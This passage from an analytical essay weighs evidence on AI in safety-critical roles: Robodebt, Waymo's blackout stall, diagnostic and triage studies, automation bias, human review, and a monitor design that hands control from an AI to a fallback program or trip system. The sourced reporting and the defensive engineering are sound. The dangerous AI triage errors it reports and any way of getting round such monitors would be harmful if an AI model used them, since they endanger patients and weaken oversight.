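A better defense is that large accidents do additional harm. If a fault injures a million patients in a month, hospitals fill up and people with unrelated illnesses die for lack of a bed. Others may stop trusting doctors and miss treatment they need. Regulators who minimize average harm can include these losses. Estimating them case by case seems more sensible than squaring the number of deaths, though it is harder.

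The choice makes a practical difference. If the program in the million-patient example had a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a shared fault instead of 1 percent, it would cause an average of 1,000 errors a year, compared with the doctors' 10,000. A year in which the fault occurred would still bring a million errors. Anyone who preferred the doctors would have to argue that avoiding this rare disaster was worth an average of 9,000 more errors a year.

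### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated process, which became known as Robodebt, to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The process used arithmetic called income averaging, not AI, so it shows the effects of scale without the difficulties of machine learning.

The process took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman was unemployed and on benefits for six months, then found work and earned A$26,000 in the next six. Averaging would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had earned nothing. She would then appear to have hidden her earnings and to owe money. Peter Whiteford, a social security expert who wrote a report for the later inquiry, told ANU Reporter that experts had long known that many recipients' earnings varied through the year.

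The averaging gave roughly the right answer for people with steady incomes. For the others, it repeated the same error every time, and quickly. According to LSJ, a law journal, the government went from a limited release to sending more than 20,000 notices per week before Christmas 2016. Mortgage Business reports that the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The New Daily (2023) reports that it collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them.

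A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). The commission's witnesses included mothers of young people who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Information Age, a magazine for computing professionals, presented the findings as a warning about government use of AI as well as simpler automation.

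The error was large and came to light quickly. The Robodebt Royal Commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government did not stop raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. In the meantime, a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the government kept using it for everyone else.

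In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. Central control made this correction possible, but it also let one institution keep the error going for three years. If hundreds of local offices had each chosen their own method, some would probably have dropped averaging much earlier.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Fortune (2025) describes videos of cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, that stopped at the dark lights and did not cross. Some stopped in the middle of the intersection, and other drivers had to swerve around them.

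Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) explains that the cars treat such an intersection as a four-way stop but occasionally request a remote check before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested checks at once that a backlog built up, and some held up traffic while they waited. Waymo then suspended its service and told the cars to pull over and park.

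A few invented numbers show why the backlog formed. Suppose 600 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. Ten people can handle the one request that arrives each minute. If a power cut makes 300 cars ask at once, the same ten people need half an hour to answer them all, and the last car is stuck until then. The staff and the cars are working as they should, but the company planned for requests that arrive independently.

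Waymo introduced the remote check as a precaution when it had few cars, and the check had worked in smaller power cuts. The problem appears only when many cars need help at once, so neither a test of one car at one dark intersection nor the company's crash record would have revealed it.

The failure seems to have caused delays rather than injuries, and the power cut would have jammed the streets even without Waymo. But Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen taxis could block roads in an earthquake, flood or fire. It adds that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. An earthquake could do the same, so cars that depend on a remote check might be unable to get one when ambulances most need clear streets.

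### One fix for everyone

Three days after the power cut, Waymo announced a software update for its whole fleet, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). The update would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross intersections more decisively when the traffic lights were out. Nobody could teach every human driver in San Francisco a new rule that quickly.

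A shared error can also be easier to find. Suppose a prescribing program gives the wrong drug to one patient in 1,000, always because of the same interaction between two medicines. One set of records covering a million patients will contain 1,000 such cases, and an analyst who compares them has a good chance of spotting the pattern. If 10,000 doctors with 100 patients each make the same mistake instead, each doctor will see such a case about once in ten years and may put it down to bad luck. Hedden and Raghavan similarly argue that discrimination in hiring may be easier to detect and remove if every outcome comes from one algorithm's ranking.

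These advantages are greatest for frequent, mild errors, because developers can find and correct them before they do much damage. The advantages are much smaller for rare, severe errors, since the first sign of one may be a disaster. They also depend on someone keeping good records and being willing to act on them, and the Australian government was unwilling to act.

A central update can also spread a new fault to everyone. Developers can reduce this danger by releasing each update to a few users first. In the million-patient example, a company that tried every update on 1 percent of patients would limit a bad one to 10,000 errors, as many as the doctors make every year, if it noticed the errors before releasing the update more widely. Testing updates this way would not help against a change in the outside world, such as a new strain of a disease, which would affect the old and new versions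 alike. To guard against such changes, a health service would need some doctors who still made decisions without the program.

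## Are people more reliable than AI?

The main objection to the advice against AI is that doctors and drivers fail too, so a program's failure rate means little until someone compares it with theirs. This objection supplies the argument's missing premise by setting the tolerable limit *t* at the error rate of whoever would otherwise decide. If doctors give the wrong drug to 2 percent of patients and a program does so to 1 percent, then for every 10,000 patients, refusing to use the program means 100 more patients get the wrong drug.

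Without an AI program, someone who has chest pain at three in the morning, a long way from a hospital, may have to guess what to do because there is no doctor to ask. A program that is too unreliable for a city clinic can therefore be well worth using in a village that has no doctor.

### Formulas against experts

Psychologists were comparing experts with simple formulas long before modern AI. In 1954 Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed about 20 studies in which both had predicted the same things, such as which students would get good grades or which prisoners would offend again after parole. Such a formula might add up points for a prisoner's age and past convictions and predict a new offense above a certain total. In all but one study, the formulas did about as well as the experts or better.

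In 2000 William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. The experts were clearly better in only eight studies, and in most of those they had information that the formula lacked. In about half of the remaining studies the formula was more accurate, and in the other half the two were nearly tied.

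Formulas have the advantage of giving the same answer to the same facts every time, which a tired or distracted expert may not do. Meehl did describe a situation in which a person should overrule a formula. Suppose it predicts that a man will go to the movies tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the prediction. However, experts tend to see such exceptions where there are none, so they overrule good predictions too often.

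This research supports AI less directly than it seems to. Meehl's formulas were short enough for anyone to read, and they were perfectly consistent, which helped them outperform experts. Rabanser and colleagues found that AI agents often fail at tasks they have already completed, so agents can lack that consistency. But the research is a good reason not to assume that an expert's judgment is safer.

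### Diagnosis in a simulation

The figures for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft described in the journal Science in October 2026, strongly favor AI. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, the system correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist doctors who could consult reference materials got 36.1 percent right. On 325 more typical cases from an emergency department, the system scored 80.3 percent and the doctors 46.8 percent.

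No patients took part. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case begins with two or three sentences about the patient. In one case, a 29-year-old woman has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding near her tonsils, and antibiotics haven't helped. The doctor or the AI can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model that has the whole case file acts as a gatekeeper and releases a finding only when the doctor or the AI asks for it. If they order a test that the file doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. A second language model grades the diagnosis from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, since treatment would then be largely the same as for the true disease.

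MAI-DxO is a single language model that plays a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two keep costs down and check the panel's work. In one case, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, focused on poisoning by antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and got the diagnosis right for $795.

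AI both ran the test and graded it, but Nori and colleagues checked its work fairly well. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found eight questionable ones, none of which gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the AI grader about five.

The choice of doctors and cases matters more. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard, but the comparison left them out, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The doctors also had to type questions into a chat window, so they couldn't see or examine anyone. In the earlier version, they weren't allowed to look anything up either, and they scored 20 percent.

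None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore couldn't measure false alarms, and a system excellent at recognizing rare diseases might also diagnose them in people with a cold. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary medicine, but they cover only patients the hospital later admitted.

The answer key for the emergency cases may also contain mistakes. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians reviewed 71 of the cases and corrected the recorded diagnosis in 13. If the unreviewed records were wrong as often, a perfect diagnostician would match the key only about 82 percent of the time. In that case, the system may be more accurate than its 80 percent score suggests, or part of that score may come from matching the hospital's mistakes.

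Even with these reservations, AI's lead over doctors is too large to dismiss. Most of it comes from general-purpose models, which keep improving, rather than from the panel. UA.News reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9 percent on the hard cases with only a short prompt, and that the panel added about four points. The panel made no significant difference on the emergency cases. It helped weaker models more, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46 to nearly 69 percent.

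MAI-DxO easily beat the doctors, but it was still wrong in about one case in five or six. An engineer who wanted fewer than one failure in 1,000 uses would reject both the system and the doctors. Hospitals can't reject both, because patients still need a diagnosis.

### Tests with real patients

Another system, Google's AMIE, has taken medical histories from real patients. Researchers from Google and a Boston hospital had it chat with people who had booked urgent primary care appointments. According to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, clinicians monitored the chats and could step in if a patient was at risk. They did not have to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety reasons, though they noted one invented fact and clarified something in five cases.

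By the 3/*n* rule, 98 conversations without a safety stop show only that the rate of such stops is probably below 3 percent. The clinic had also screened out emergencies beforehand. Libnanews' *AMIE* adds that the eventual diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56 percent of cases and among its first seven in 90 percent. Evaluators who didn't know which plans came from AMIE found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was unfair to AMIE, which had no physical examination or complete medical record to go on, but it would also lack these if a patient relied on it alone.

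Much better evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, because it was large and assigned women at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them spot possible cancers.

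| Outcome | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists with AI therefore detected more cancers without raising more false alarms, and they had fewer scans to read. The main outcome, in the last row of the table, was the rate of cancers that turn up between screenings, because these are often ones that screening missed. The rate was 12 percent lower with AI, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI method if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher, which they narrowly did. The trial therefore shows that AI made this outcome at most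 slightly worse, but it does not prove that AI improved it.

The percentages imply that screening found roughly 80 more cancers with AI (about 340, compared with 260 without it), yet only about 11 fewer turned up between screenings. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may still save lives, but some might never have done any harm even if left untreated, and treating those would have been unnecessary. Longer follow-up could show how many were harmless.

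At least one radiologist read each scan, so the trial doesn't show how the program would do alone. But besides advising, the program decided by itself which women would get a second reader, and an error in that decision could lead to a death. A blanket ban on AI in such decisions would have excluded this method, which looks at least as safe as the one it replaced.

### Chatbots and emergencies

The evidence is less favorable for the chatbots that people consult at home. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to help users judge how urgently they need a doctor. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 60 descriptions of patients, varying details such as race, sex and what relatives said, which produced 960 responses. Three doctors decided in advance how urgent each case was. In 33 of 64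 responses about emergencies (52 percent), the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

In the asthma case, a man was still wheezing after using his inhaler four times. The chatbot identified the carbon dioxide building up in his blood as an early sign of poor breathing. It then dismissed the danger, partly because he could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and colleagues write that no experienced clinician would have delayed his care.

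The 52 percent figure is a poor guide to emergencies in general because all 64 responses concerned two conditions, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a further test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. Combining both sets would lower the rate to 17 percent. Neither figure is the rate users face, which depends on the emergencies they have.

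It was harder to excuse how the chatbot responded to a description of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses when the description gave only his symptoms, but in none of 16 when the description also included normal blood tests, which had no bearing on his risk of suicide. Parnas warned about this kind of hidden surprise in ordinary software.

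*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) objects that Ramaswamy and colleagues made the chatbot choose one of four letters in their test and forbade it to ask questions, although a doctor on the phone would ask some. The objection is fair for a chatbot that talks to users, but much weaker for a program that decides by itself whether to send an ambulance, because that program has to choose one action or another. Real users may also describe their symptoms less clearly than doctors do.

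The doctors decided the correct answers for the test, but nobody measured how often a nurse on a telephone line, or the patient's own family, would have made the same mistakes. The results are good evidence that ChatGPT Health had dangerous faults in early 2026, but they can't show that people would have done better.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found that the chatbots rated an emergency as less urgent than it was 23 times, and reported high confidence each time. They reported high confidence in almost 96 percent of all their answers, right or wrong, so high confidence in all 23 errors is about what one would expect if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. A clinic where a nurse checked only the answers the chatbot was unsure of would have missed all 23.

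### Good answers that don't reach the patient

A chatbot can give the right answer when tested alone and still fail to help the people who use it. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford gave about 1,300 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what to do. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. The chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when the researchers gave them the descriptions directly. People who used the chatbots did so in less than 35 percent of cases, which was no better than the people who used their normal methods.

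Users left out important symptoms and didn't always pick the right one from the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots were from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for the information they need, as AMIE was designed to do. Still, the experiment is a strong warning against judging a medical chatbot by its exam results, because how patients fare also depends on the conversation.

Epic, a company that makes software for medical records, sold hospitals a program to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan checked the program against more than 38,000 hospital stays and found that it performed much worse than Epic had reported. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm in 18 percent of all stays, and only 12 percent of its alarms were correct.

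The program looked even worse when compared with doctors. Of 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not treated promptly with antibiotics. Doctors had already acted in most of the other cases it caught. Epic later overhauled the program, which was far simpler than today's AI, so these numbers are out of date. But they show why a hospital should use its own patients to measure how much a program adds to what its staff already do.

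### Driving

Driving offers the best record of AI making safety-critical decisions without a person at the controls. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the crashes of the company's driverless taxis with those of human drivers. The taxis had driven 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin by the end of January 2025. They were in 85 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance (95 percent confidence interval 39 to 99 percent), and 92 percent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo later reported a 91 percent reduction in serious-injury crashes over 96 million miles, up to June 2025.

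The result depends partly on how the crash rate for human drivers is estimated. Kusano and colleagues used police records of crashes in the same cities, excluding freeways, and adjusted for the neighborhoods where the taxis drove and for unreported injuries. They counted every crash a vehicle was in, whoever caused it, which avoids arguments about blame.

The human drivers in the comparison include people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. A passenger who would otherwise take a taxi with a sober professional driver might gain much less than 85 percent. For a pedestrian, though, the average driver is the right comparison, because nobody crossing a street can choose who is driving toward them. Waymo's cars are also new and well maintained, while many human drivers have older ones, so some of the difference may come from the car rather than the AI.

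Waymo made this comparison itself, but it used crash reports that regulators require and published its data, so outsiders can check much of the work. An error large enough to reverse the result seems unlikely.

The taxis haven't driven enough miles to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would kill about 0.6 people in 56.7 million miles and about one person in 96 million miles. A record of no deaths, or of one, would be unsurprising whether the taxis were as deadly as human drivers or ten times safer. The reduction in serious injuries makes fewer deaths likely, since many of the same crashes cause both, but doesn't prove that the taxis cause fewer deaths.

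### What a better average leaves out

Comparing error rates treats all errors alike. Suppose doctors make 500 errors per 10,000 patients and 1 percent of these are fatal, while a program makes 200 errors and 5 percent are fatal. The program makes fewer errors, but its errors kill ten people instead of five. Researchers should therefore compare the average harm from each option as well as the number of errors.

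The accuracy score in the MAI-DxO test doesn't show how dangerous the wrong diagnoses were. On the test's grading scale, a diagnosis gets a 3 if it names the right kind of disease but makes a major mistake about the details, and a 1 if following it would probably harm the patient. The accuracy score counts both as wrong, so two diagnosticians with the same score could differ greatly in how dangerous they were. Publishing the full spread of grades would show this difference.

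Severe errors are also the hardest to compare, because a trial with a few thousand patients can easily miss a fatal error that happens once in 20,000 cases. Doctors make rare fatal errors too, but people have had a long time to learn to recognize these and take precautions. A program may fail in ways that nobody has thought to guard against. That is a reasonable argument for introducing the program gradually, though the argument weakens as people gain experience with it.

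An average error rate can also hide differences between groups of patients. Suppose doctors make errors with 5 percent of patients in every group. A program lowers this to 2 percent for nine-tenths of patients but raises it to 20 percent for the rest, who might have a rare condition or speak a language that was rare in the training data. The overall rate falls to 3.8 percent, but one patient in ten faces four times the previous risk of an error. If the hospital can identify these patients, it can send them to a doctor and use the program for the others, lowering the overall rate to 2.3 percent. If it can't, it must decide whether to accept a higher risk for some patients in order to reduce the risk for the rest.

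Finding such a group takes a lot of data. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant difference in how often ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency of Black and white patients' cases. But the study was too small to offer much reassurance, since its results were compatible with anything from an 8-point advantage for Black patients to a 14-point disadvantage.

People who object to AI for these reasons also have to count the harm of not using it. In the Swedish trial, ordinary screening missed 262 of every 1,000 cancers and screening with AI missed 195, a difference of 67. Some of those 67 women might never have become ill, but others may be diagnosed later if a health service rejects the program. Nobody will be able to identify them, because a doctor who misses a tumor can't know that the program would have found it. A patient harmed by a program is much easier to identify and may sue. Hospitals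 and regulators are therefore likely to fear harm from using AI more than equal harm from refusing it.

Uncertainty by itself doesn't justify waiting. Suppose engineers are 80 percent sure that a driverless car would prevent 1,000 deaths in its first year of wide use, but see a 20 percent chance that it would cause 1,000 more. On average, releasing it would save 0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000 = 600 lives that year. Waiting a year for better evidence would therefore mean 600 more deaths on average, and would be worthwhile only if it prevented greater losses later. If the company could withdraw the car as soon as the deaths began to mount, there would be little reason to wait. But if the bad outcome were 100,000 deaths instead of 1,000, the expected deaths would far exceed the expected lives saved, and they would still be slightly higher if the chance of that outcome were only 1 percent.

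## Can a person or a simpler system catch the errors?

A hospital that doubts an AI program can still use it if something else checks each answer before it takes effect. The checker is usually a person, an arrangement engineers call a *human in the loop*, but it can be a device as simple as a valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. Gershenson's advice on prescribing and the first stage of Nolla's acne pilot both rely on a human checker.

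### How many errors get through

The value of a check depends on two numbers. If *p* is the AI's error rate, and *m* is the chance that the checker misses an error, given that the AI has made it, then

rate of errors that get through = *p* × *m*.

Suppose an AI picks the wrong drug once in 100 prescriptions, and a doctor who judges the same cases without seeing the AI's answers would miss 10 percent of those errors. In 10,000 prescriptions, the AI makes 100 errors and 10 reach patients. But if the doctor sees the AI's answers first and misses half of its errors, 50 reach patients.

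Hospitals need to measure *m* on cases the AI gets wrong, with its answer on the doctor's screen. They shouldn't estimate it from how often doctors err in general, because the AI's errors may fall mostly on hard cases, where doctors do badly too. Similarly, the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment tended to fail on the same inputs.

Reviewers can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the example, the doctor who misses half the errors corrects the other 50. If the same doctor wrongly changes 1 percent of the 9,900 right answers, that adds 99 errors, and patients get 149 wrong drugs instead of the 100 they would have got without review. This doctor's review reduces the total only if it wrongly changes fewer than about one right answer in 200. If the AI erred only once in 1,000 prescriptions, the limit would be about one in 2,000.

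### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues) tested 27 radiologists for it. Each graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast scan looks, and saw a suggested grade for each one. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

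| Radiologists | Correct grades after a right suggestion | Correct grades after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 percent | 19.8 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 percent | 24.8 percent |
| Very experienced | 82.3 percent | 45.5 percent |

According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2023), the very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice and still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

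In the formula, *m* was between 55 and 80 percent. The experiment can't show how much of that was automation bias, because it compared wrong advice only with right advice, not with no advice. The radiologists may have misgraded some of the 12 scans even without the AI. *Augmentation or erosion*, an October 2026 review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to hospitals, since the AI was simulated. A clinic would not keep using an AI that was wrong on 30 percent of scans for long. But users would have less reason to suspect a more accurate one, so they might check its advice less carefully.

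In the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, once with an AI's markings and once without. On scans where the AI had marked a false alarm, the inexperienced readers gave a clean result in 19 of 30 readings on their own but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience may therefore protect readers from being misled by the AI, though nine readers are too few to settle it. Aneurysms that the AI misses may be harder to catch than false alarms, because there is no marking for the reader to examine and reject.

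### Do people and AI do better together?

Gershenson claims that people and machines do best together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tests this idea by combining 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, a fairly large gain, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. So AI usually improves a person's performance, but adding a person often doesn't improve on AI alone.

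It mattered a great deal which of them was better to begin with. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same screens and an AI of the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
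| Identifying birds | 81 percent | 73 percent | 90 percent |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 percent | 73 percent | 69 percent |

The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The people reading hotel reviews did barely better than chance, and they changed more of the AI's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Two popular remedies, showing people the AI's confidence and explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

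This weakens the case for having a doctor approve every decision forever. If AI becomes clearly better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, as it already seems to be in Microsoft's simulation, a doctor's approval may well add errors on average. But the experiments measured average performance, often with students or paid online workers, and the AI in them is now old. A reviewer could also lower average accuracy slightly and still make a system safer by stopping a few fatal errors.

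A hospital could try to get that benefit without the drawback by giving the reviewer a narrower job, such as blocking overdoses and leaving close calls alone. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Their results leaned in favor of doing so but were far from conclusive. The Swedish mammography trial, in which a program decided how many radiologists would read each scan, is better evidence that a planned division of labor can work.

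### Why it is hard to watch a machine

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge anticipated much of this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise chemical plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate whatever they can, often because they consider the human operator unreliable, but leave that same operator to step in when the automation fails.

Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers may try to force attention by making operators write down the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Alarms help, but somebody has to notice when an alarm isn't working.

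Taking over from an automated system is no easier than monitoring it. Bainbridge observed that operators who controlled a plant by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator who has only been watching lacks that feel and may have seconds to act. Skills also fade without practice, and an emergency requires more skill than normal operation. Finally, companies install a computer because it decides better or faster than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether its decisions are right, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

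A doctor who approves an AI's prescriptions is more likely to catch errors than someone watching a steady dial, because each prescription requires a decision. But approval can become a habit when errors are rare enough. A doctor who checks 40 prescriptions a day will see an error every two or three days if the AI errs once in 100 prescriptions, and about once a working year if it errs once in 10,000.

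Even if the doctor stops catching anything, only one prescription in 10,000 is wrong, a tenth of the error rate for the weaker AI with the attentive reviewer in the earlier example. The danger is that the AI could suddenly get worse, perhaps after a faulty update, when the doctor is out of the habit of finding errors.

Bainbridge recommended that operators practise regularly, either at the real controls for part of each shift or on a simulator. She also recommended training them in general strategies, because they can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. She noted that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, since its operators get the least practice. A company that buys AI to save on staff is unlikely to want to make that investment.

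### Do doctors lose the skill to check?

Some evidence suggests that doctors who perform colonoscopies are losing skill at finding adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the clinics then used the AI on some days and switched it off on others, although some accounts suggest that they withdrew it.

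In the three months or so before the AI arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations done on days when the AI was off, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). On days when the AI was on, the rate was 25.3 percent, no better than before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues point out that earlier trials may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined.

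But other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggests that the extra workload may have caused the fall (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). The mix of patients may also have changed, because Poland had suspended its national screening program in January 2022, which let the clinics take more people from their waiting lists. Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if those high rates were partly luck. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about six per 100 examinations.

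*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
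| Inexperienced | 31.9 percent | 39.5 percent | 36.3 percent |
| Experienced | 28.3 percent | 26.7 percent | 27.2 percent |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group performed significantly better or worse afterwards than before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval narrowly excludes a lasting fall as large as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies counted different things.

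Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary, and appear only while doctors still use the AI for some of their work. That would be more reassuring for a hospital that gives up its AI for good than for one whose AI breaks down, because doctors at the second hospital would be in the same position as the Polish doctors on a day without AI. A health service that wants some doctors to work without the program, as insurance against a shared fault, might do well to choose doctors who don't use it on other days either.

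### Policies that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on the subject from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials must be free to overrule the machine, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining the word precisely.

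Green first objects that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges make the opposite mistake with the scores that predict whether a defendant will offend again. They often overrule the algorithm, but typically to lock up people whose scores favored release. In the terms used earlier, the police had a high *m*, while the judges may have been changing right answers to wrong ones.

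The second objection is that a useless safeguard can be worse than none. An agency that would hesitate to let a doubtful algorithm decide by itself will buy it if an official has to sign off on each decision. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that official.

The second objection seems stronger than the first. Green himself mentions a contrary case, in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Later results from Vaccaro and colleagues also show that people can improve on an AI at tasks they do better than it does. Whether a reviewer helps seems to depend on the reviewer, the task and the machine, which is a good reason not to write a law that assumes a reviewer will help.

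Before an agency uses an algorithm, Green would make it publish evidence that its staff can oversee that particular algorithm, and win public approval. He doesn't want governments to ban algorithms or to let them decide without human review. The evidence needn't be expensive. An agency could give its reviewers a few hundred past cases, plant known errors among the algorithm's answers, and count how many errors the reviewers catch and how many right answers they wrongly change. It should do this in a trial rather than in daily work, because Bainbridge warned that operators who meet artificial failures will stop trusting the system.

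A reviewer could also record a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. That should bring *m* closer to the 10 percent for the doctor who judged alone, but the reviewer would then do all the work the AI was supposed to save.

### Safeguards that ignore how the AI works

Engineers often prefer an automated checker because, unlike a person, it can't get bored. In *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, Winther and Fredriksen (2025) of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology argue that people can use AI safely without first proving that the AI is safe. They accept that neither testing nor proof is yet enough for large neural networks in the most critical roles, so they rely on safeguards outside the network.

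Their preferred design starts from a plant that already has an ordinary control program and a separate safety function. A nuclear reactor, for example, has a trip system that shuts it down when a reading passes a limit. Engineers add the AI as a second controller, plus a monitor that watches the state of the plant. In each cycle of the control loop, the monitor selects either the AI or the ordinary program to control the next cycle. If the AI starts to make conditions in the plant worse, the ordinary program takes over, and if that isn't enough, the trip system shuts the plant down. An erratic AI then reduces production but doesn't injure anyone. The engineers still have to show that neither the AI nor the monitor can interfere with the trip system.

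Some plants have no separate safety function. The monitor and the old program must then keep the plant safe between them, and engineers have to show three things:

- The monitor will notice trouble and switch controllers before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old program can recover from the situation it inherits.
- Nothing the AI or the monitor does can stop the old program from working.

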